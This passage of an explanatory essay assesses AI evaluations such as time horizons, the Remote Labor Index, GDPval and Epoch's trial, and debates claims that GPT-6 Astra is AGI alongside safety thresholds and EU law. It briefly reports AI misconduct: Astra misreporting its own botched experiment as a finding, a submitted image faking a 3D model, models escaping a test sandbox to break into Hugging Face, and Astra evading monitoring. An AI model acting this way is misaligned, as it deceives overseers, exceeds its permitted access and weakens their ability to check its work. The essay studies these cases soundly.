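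The model fits METR's results only roughly. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The table applies both Ord's formula and METR's curve to a 27-hour horizon. The last column, which shows METR's curve, uses the slope implied by METR's two estimates for Opus 4.5, so it is an illustration and not a measurement of any current model.

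| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with Opus 4.5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54 hours | 177 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 38 seconds |

Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and succeeded more often on long ones than it would have with a constant failure rate, probably because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. It fails some five-minute tasks every time and completes some two-day tasks routinely. The 99% row is the least reliable, because a tester would need hundreds of short tasks to distinguish a 99% success rate from 97%.

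Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50% but have also grown exponentially. So the choice of reliability threshold matters less for judging how fast models are improving than for judging what they can do unsupervised today.

Google DeepMind tests reliability directly with Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. One task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts.

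The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.6% of families. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The rule is still useful, because an agent has to get many small steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would probably make at least one mistake within 23 steps.

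Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly when models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. The exam therefore largely tests visual perception and doesn't show that models are unreliable at simple tasks in general. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. If future versions contain many of these questions, low scores will partly reflect how people chose them.

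### Freelance projects and office work

Some tests come closer to Nilsson's idea by using paid work. The best known is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three trained experts compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

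OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. One task is to prepare a quote for a client as an account manager at a medical equipment company. Professionals wrote the tasks for the test, and experts compare the AI's output with a human's but don't have to accept or reject it on a client's behalf. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, Mercor's set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents puts the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, as on a real office computer.

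Epoch AI's October 2026 trial of six models on 11 of its own tasks was much smaller but closer to a real job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, but only one attempt at each task and no human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new research.

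| Test | Work | Average time for a person | Top score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) | Projects a client would accept |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | Outputs at least as good as a professional's |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in finance, consulting and law | 2 hours | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Tasks that meet a list of criteria |
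| Epoch's trial | 11 tasks from one organisation | – | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Requirements met |

All of these scores were rising quickly. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5% in October 2025. The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the later figure, but Mercor revised the test between the two. GDPval's top score has very likely risen since February too.

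Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output, so Epoch's 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten in about one attempt out of 74. The unmet requirements also tended to be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (units of text) to answer with, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a key finding about the models. A person repeating the experiment might fix the limit in a minute, but would first have to notice the mistake.

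Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps a test difficult, but the score can then stay the same while models take over more of the work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models again, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. None of the six met the standard for employees.

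Within the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from these projects. The index has the longest tasks in the table and by far the lowest score, but the low score probably has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. Most of the projects call for images, sound or 3D models, while the other tests mostly call for text and office documents.

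This limits what METR's figure can show about a whole system. Length is a fair stand-in for difficulty in software, but across work as varied as freelancing, models don't start to fail at any single length. A model that always succeeded at half the kinds of project and always failed at the rest would score 50% at every length, so it would have no time horizon.

### What the benchmarks would have suggested

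OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra got nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier and ARC-AGI-3, and a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A month later, Astra couldn't reliably produce charts and short reports to the standard of Epoch, a small research organisation. A reader who took the test scores as a measure of the whole system would have overestimated how well Astra could do this work.

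Yet the benchmarks were quite a good guide to which models were best. Astra was joint first on Epoch's index in October, and Fable 5.1 was only three points behind. The two also led Epoch's trial, where open models that anyone can download struggled even with well-defined tasks. Brand and Burnham expect scores on tests of paid work to rise as AI becomes more useful, but not in proportion to the number of whole jobs it can do.

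The Center for AI Safety found a similar pattern when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. One of those projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work AI systems have difficulty with. Graders of long, varied work need many of the abilities that the work requires.

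The gap is even larger for a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Models can write most of the code for such a project, so the difficulty seems to be choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. Epoch's trial and METR's judgement tasks showed the same weakness. However, all three concern AI research, and models may have different weaknesses in other work.

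### Do these tests escape the original problem?

Tests of long, varied work avoid an important weakness of separate skill tests, because they can show whether the parts of a project fit together. A client who wants an animated advertisement needs the pictures, timing and voiceover to match, and an AI that does each of them well may still produce an advertisement that nobody would buy. Separate tests of drawing, timing and sound would miss this. The failed projects on the Remote Labor Index included plans for a house whose design changed from one view to the next, a fault that can occur even when each picture is right on its own.

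The tests cover much less of human work than their names suggest. The Remote Labor Index draws on 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the site where the freelancers found their clients. It leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client and jobs whose results take a long time to appear. Those exclusions would rule out many of the chess teacher's best moments. GDPval and APEX-Agents also give the AI one set of instructions and take one set of results. Brand and Burnham conclude that an AI with perfect scores would change how people do their jobs, but that the scores would not show it could do the whole job.

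These tests are small because they are expensive to run. Scale Labs can't evaluate new agents very often because trained people have to open and compare each piece of work. Epoch used only 11 tasks, so each task accounts for about nine percentage points of a model's average score. Five such organisations would still cover only a tiny sample of the jobs Nilsson had in mind.

Finding the cause of a system's behaviour, a difficulty Laird and colleagues described in 2009, is as serious a problem now as it was then. Scale Labs classified the early failures and found poor quality in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7%, faulty files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some projects failed in more than one way. These categories describe faults in the work, not their causes inside the system. A truncated video might come from bad planning, a badly operated program or a budget that ran out.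 Changing one component at a time would help to find the cause, but each change means paying the judges again.

A long project is therefore a better test of whether a system's abilities work together, while short tests are better for finding which ability is weak. Neither measures how close the system is to completion. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray, who worked on the Soar architecture, that a design which meets some of the requirements for general intelligence can't necessarily be extended to meet the rest. A rise in score from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't show that a design can be extended in this way.

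### What is the system?

All of these scores measure a model together with its harness. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety now runs each model in its maker's coding tool, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The AI has up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acts as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center added this critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and reports that the critic improves the results.

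The earliest agents had much less help. They had at most $30 for each project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from the harness. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools. Its budget was $150, against $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because it costs more to run. Most of the difference in scores probably comes from the model, although nobody can be sure without giving both the same amount of work to do.

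An agent can also fail because of weaknesses in other systems that its harness uses. In one early set-up, agents made videos with Google's Veo model, which was bad at drawing text. An agent could plan an advertisement well and still fail because the on-screen text was wrong. It makes sense to count this failure against the product, since the client gets the video, but it would be odd to count it against the agent's language model.

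As with the Google and Hendrycks tests, what counts as the system depends on whether the tester is judging a product or a model. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, a researcher should keep the harness fixed and change the model, then do the reverse. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is informative only because both used the same model. With a large team of agents, the tester also has to say whether the score belongs to one agent or to the organisation. A company's ability to build an aircraft that no employee could build alone doesn't show that its employees are more intelligent than they seemed.

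How much people change a system between tasks matters more for judging its generality than how many parts it has. Laird and colleagues had suggested measuring this as the extra knowledge, training or engineering that a system needs before it can do a new task. Watson needed a lot of all three to move from *Jeopardy!* to medicine. Fable 5 designed rings, animated advertisements and drew floor plans with the same harness and no new program for each task. Most of the work wasn't good enough to sell, but a score of 15.8% without such changes is better evidence of generality than a higher score from a system that its makers had rebuilt for every kind of project.

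## Which decisions can rest on task thresholds, and which need a global milestone?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." If they were right, AI had passed the best-known global milestone, yet hardly anyone had to do anything differently. In the same week OpenAI was limiting who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities because the model had reached a much narrower threshold.

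### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In an interview recorded before the release, which 卜 summarises in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

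Huang gave no definition of AGI. He had already declared its arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). He also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He could still be right, but that interest is a reason to want the evidence he left out.

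A week after the release, AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society had direct evidence from ARC-AGI-3 and from OpenAI's own tests of computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Astra was nearly perfect on FrontierMath's hardest tier but scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could point only to earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers can't account for. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. These missing results don't count for or against Astra.

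The society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and it also addressed whose abilities count. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof is therefore evidence of what the two models can do together, not of what Astra can do alone.

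A company might have one model that proves theorems, another that controls robots and a third that designs proteins. Unless one of them can use the others, together they are more like a "big-switch" machine than the chess teacher. Whether to count their abilities together depends on the decision being made. A government worried about what a company could do should count all its models, including unreleased ones, while a customer who wants one product to replace an employee should count only what that product can do.

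Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) draws the bolder conclusion that the amount of disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived. This argument is weak because the article itself describes four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value (OpenAI), learning efficiency (Chollet), a profile of cognitive abilities (Google DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (Anthropic). A system could satisfy one definition and fail another for years, and people would disagree throughout about whether it was AGI.

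### Ten tasks and a bet

Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He pointed to the ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, which began as a bet. If AI systems can perform eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if the chance of success is 10/11, or about 91%. These are the tasks, in shortened form:

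1. Watch a new film and explain the plot and the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize.
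8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The bet improves on Huang's statement because it has a date, a panel of judges and a counting rule that both sides accepted in advance. But a reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post objected, as Forrester does, that tasks 7 to 9 require more than AGI, because very few people could do any of them. The counting rule makes the problem worse, because a system that did all seven of the other tasks would still need one of these three, so the chess teacher would fail.

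*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, takes its criteria from two earlier essays that covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans, so the criteria mix the two standards. Passing would be strong evidence that a system was general, but failing would be little evidence of whether it was as general as an ordinary person. The terms of the bet also refer to "AI systems" in the plural, so the judges may have to decide whether different systems can each complete a few of the tasks. If they can, Brundage could win without any single system being general.

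Forrester also objects that Marcus helped to develop the ten-ability definition of AGI and then moved the debate to this other list. Somebody with two standards can apply whichever one a new system fails. But Marcus published both before Astra appeared, so he didn't invent either to exclude it.

### The same milestone in different words

Some researchers thought that AI had reached general intelligence before Brockman and Huang said it had. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models already had enough breadth and depth of ability to count as generally intelligent. They did not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had said much the same in 2023, because language models could already do things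 that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Others reject such claims. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better from much less reading. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

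Walsh and the *Nature* group could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. A system that did 95% of what people can do might well have the "sufficient" breadth that the *Nature* group requires, but it would not meet Walsh's standard of matching everything. Bach adds a requirement about how the system learned, which task scores can't establish. The weakness of the *Nature* position is that "sufficient" has no agreed value, so a critic can accept the definition and set the bar higher. Walsh's standard has the opposite problem, because one odd failure could disqualify a system that has already changed most people's work.

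OpenAI's own definitions are no easier to apply. One is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, speaking to Information Age, asked which humans this meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and with what tools. Google DeepMind researchers tried to be more exact in 2023, with a scale running from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and separate ratings for narrow and general systems. But as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) notes, they didn't specify which tasks count or how many a system must perform to be general.

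A survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording can matter. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues about two milestones, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
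- **Full automation of labour** arrives when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases they asked when the milestone would become feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave a 10% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

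The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second definition even allows a different machine for each occupation, so if anything it should be met first.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. If the two milestones are really the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed people's answers. They add that the link between tasks and occupations is debatable, and that the questions differed in other ways. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents had to consider particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

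Another possible explanation fits the case for whole systems. Respondents asked about tasks may picture a long list of separate tasks, while those asked about a surgeon may picture one system handling a whole working day. Epoch's trial of AI models on its own work showed that handling a whole day can be much harder than doing the tasks separately. But this would justify a later date for occupations only if respondents didn't count combining tasks as part of "every task", and the survey can't show whether they counted it.

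The wording of the question also affected forecasts more than a year of rapid progress did. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 survey and this one, and the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is less than a fifth of the gap between the answers to the two questions.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, using as its milestone AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. The milestone differs from the earlier survey's, so the closeness of these dates to that survey's 2047 doesn't show that opinion was stable.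 The new milestone leaves out physical work, which makes it easier, and compares machines with unusually good workers, which makes it harder. The forecasts also predate Astra, since the panel answered in April and May.

| What AI has to do | When |
|---|---|
| Things that nobody directly trained it to do | By 2023 (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) |
| Show sufficient breadth and depth of ability | By February 2026 (the *Nature* comment) |
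| Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047–2050 (Forecasting Research Institute medians) |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (Grace and colleagues) |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (Grace and colleagues) |

People have used "AGI" or "human-level" for milestones like each of these. A policy that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore have started three years ago, or it might not start for another ninety.

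### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

A great deal of money once depended on a global milestone in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and received rights to use OpenAI's technology, but not AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The exclusion was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone.

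OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have struggled to interpret "most" and "economically valuable". Johnson points out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests, because declaring AGI early would free OpenAI from its obligations, while declaring it late would benefit Microsoft.

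In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning the maximum profit owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. This is much easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it is a very poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at advertising might qualify. A machine as capable as any scientist would not if it was too expensive to run at a profit.

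The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products, the largest in the agreement, had depended on the AGI milestone but would now run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

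The companies have since dropped the trigger. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it, and when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to the contract. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, such as OpenAI's plans to raise money from new investors. Still, they had good lawyers, several years and a strong incentive to find a workable test of AGI, and they ended up using a fixed term instead.

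### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's decision about Astra's hacking abilities was based on its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous abilities. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

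Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Axios, such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the threshold, it slowed the release to add safety tests. It then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber abilities.

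Nobody had to decide whether Astra was an AGI in order to do this. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it can also write a novel or load a dishwasher. The main objection to task milestones is that a specialised program might pass a test meant to measure general intelligence. That objection doesn't apply to a test of hacking, because a specialised program that passes it can still hack.

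The threshold is still not a benchmark score. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench is evidence of an ability, and somebody has to judge whether the ability extends to well-defended systems in the real world. But people can make a sensible decision while they are unsure. Suppose that an unnecessary delay costs D, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs H, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Delay is the better choice when

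p > D / (D + H)

If H is fifty times D, the company should delay whenever p is above about 2%, and a fairly rough test can settle whether it is. The same reasoning is much harder to apply to "Is this AGI?", because nobody has said what would go wrong if the answer was mistaken.

### Questions smaller than AGI

In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI lists factors he thinks will determine AI's effect on the world. The right-hand column gives the main reason each one matters.

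| Question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|
| Can AI do whole, messy jobs? | Disruption in the labour market |
| Is AI improving where the economic effects will be large? | When more people start using it, and for what |
| How consistent is the gap between leading and trailing models? | Whether leading companies can earn back their spending |
| Why do benchmark scores rise together? | What a higher capability index means |
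| Can AI do AI research? | Whether progress could speed itself up |
| Can AI learn on the fly? | Whether tests before release show the limit of what a model can do |
| How much does more thinking time help? | Which tasks come within reach as computing gets cheaper |
| How well does training carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Whether models are getting better at everything at once |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | How much faster innovation could become |

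The list doesn't include whether AI has reached AGI, but several of its questions concern the whole system, especially those about correlated scores, learning and unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can therefore study generality by asking how far an ability extends, without deciding how far it must extend to count as AGI.

Benchmarks answer some of these questions better than others. For whole jobs, Burnham's favourite evidence is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and he expects more such case studies. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little about AI in general, but a landlord or an investor would learn more from it than from another exam score. In an Epoch AI discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, Burnham accepted that they may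 answer a shrinking share of our questions. He still called this a golden age of benchmarking, because there is much more to find out about more capable models.

### What a list of thresholds can miss

As a made-up example, suppose a cyberattack takes four skills, and a company adds safeguards when a model reaches 90% on any of them. A model that scores 85% on all four crosses no threshold. If its successes are independent, it completes the whole attack 52% of the time, and with three attempts it succeeds at least once 89% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-component example, but here a fairly complete system is more worrying than its separate scores suggest.

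The remedy is to test the complete attack as well as the steps. OpenAI's Critical threshold does this because it is based on what a model can do without step-by-step guidance. But testers can only test the combinations they think of. In July 2026, OpenAI models in testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers might have inferred from a hacking score that the models were able to do this, but not that they would do it during a test.

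The harm an ability can do also depends on whether people notice its use. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious. Two models with the same hacking score may therefore need different safeguards if one is harder to monitor.

Burnham warns that tests before release can't show how capable a model could become if it keeps improving through practice afterwards, and Ou's board-game results suggest that some models now improve this way. A company may therefore have to repeat its tests after release, with the memory and tools that customers have added.

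These are good reasons to include tests of generality in a safety framework, but they don't require a global milestone. A company can respond to signs of broad, flexible ability by testing more widely and leaving a larger safety margin, long before anyone agrees to call the model an AGI.

### How the law separates tasks from generality

In 2024 the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation that fits every definition of AGI was "simply impossible". The European Union's AI Act, which became law that year, avoids this problem by regulating purposes and models separately.

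The first set of rules depends on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit is generally "high-risk", whatever technology it uses. Its provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand to suit its purpose. This is the task-oriented evaluation that Hernández-Orallo recommends for specialised systems, and it is possible here because the law already specifies the task.

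The second set covers "general-purpose AI models", which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition doesn't mention human-level ability, so it includes many models that fall short of AGI. It also doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use training computation as a rough guide. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computation its training took.

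Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A developer can estimate the figure with a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Developers can calculate this before they train the model, which is a great advantage over any test of ability. Computation is also a reasonable proxy for ability, since benchmark scores within a family of models rise steadily with it. But a more efficient training method could produce the same abilities with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include how many tasks the model can do without further training and how well it learns new ones. These two criteria come close to the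 measure of generality that Laird and colleagues suggested in 2009.

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider has to evaluate it and try to provoke harmful outputs. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Generality thus determines which developers have to run the tests, but the tests mostly cover specific abilities.

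OpenAI itself set the threshold that slowed Astra down, and it did not need permission to release the model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

### Decisions that still depend on the whole

Some decisions concern work that nobody can list in advance. A government planning schools and pensions for 2050 wants to know whether people will still be able to earn a living. It needs to estimate how widely AI will be able to replace people, and thresholds for today's jobs aren't enough because the estimate must include occupations that don't exist yet. This is close to a global milestone, but the government doesn't need to know exactly when AI will reach it. It can use a forecast of the share of paid work that machines could do, and revise its plans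 as the share changes.

Investors face a similar question and seem to answer it without relying on the term "AGI". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that markets barely reacted to Huang's claim. Economists told her that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, it should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. The lack of reaction is evidence of what investors expect, but it doesn't show what Astra can do.

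A global milestone is harder to replace when a promise depends on it. OpenAI's charter says that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Neither a list of dangerous abilities nor a calendar date can replace the milestone, because the promise depends on who is close to building a general system. But by Brockman's account OpenAI may already have passed the milestone, while by Walsh's nobody has, and the charter names no panel or test to settle the disagreement. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the promise would first need it to agree on what counts as close.
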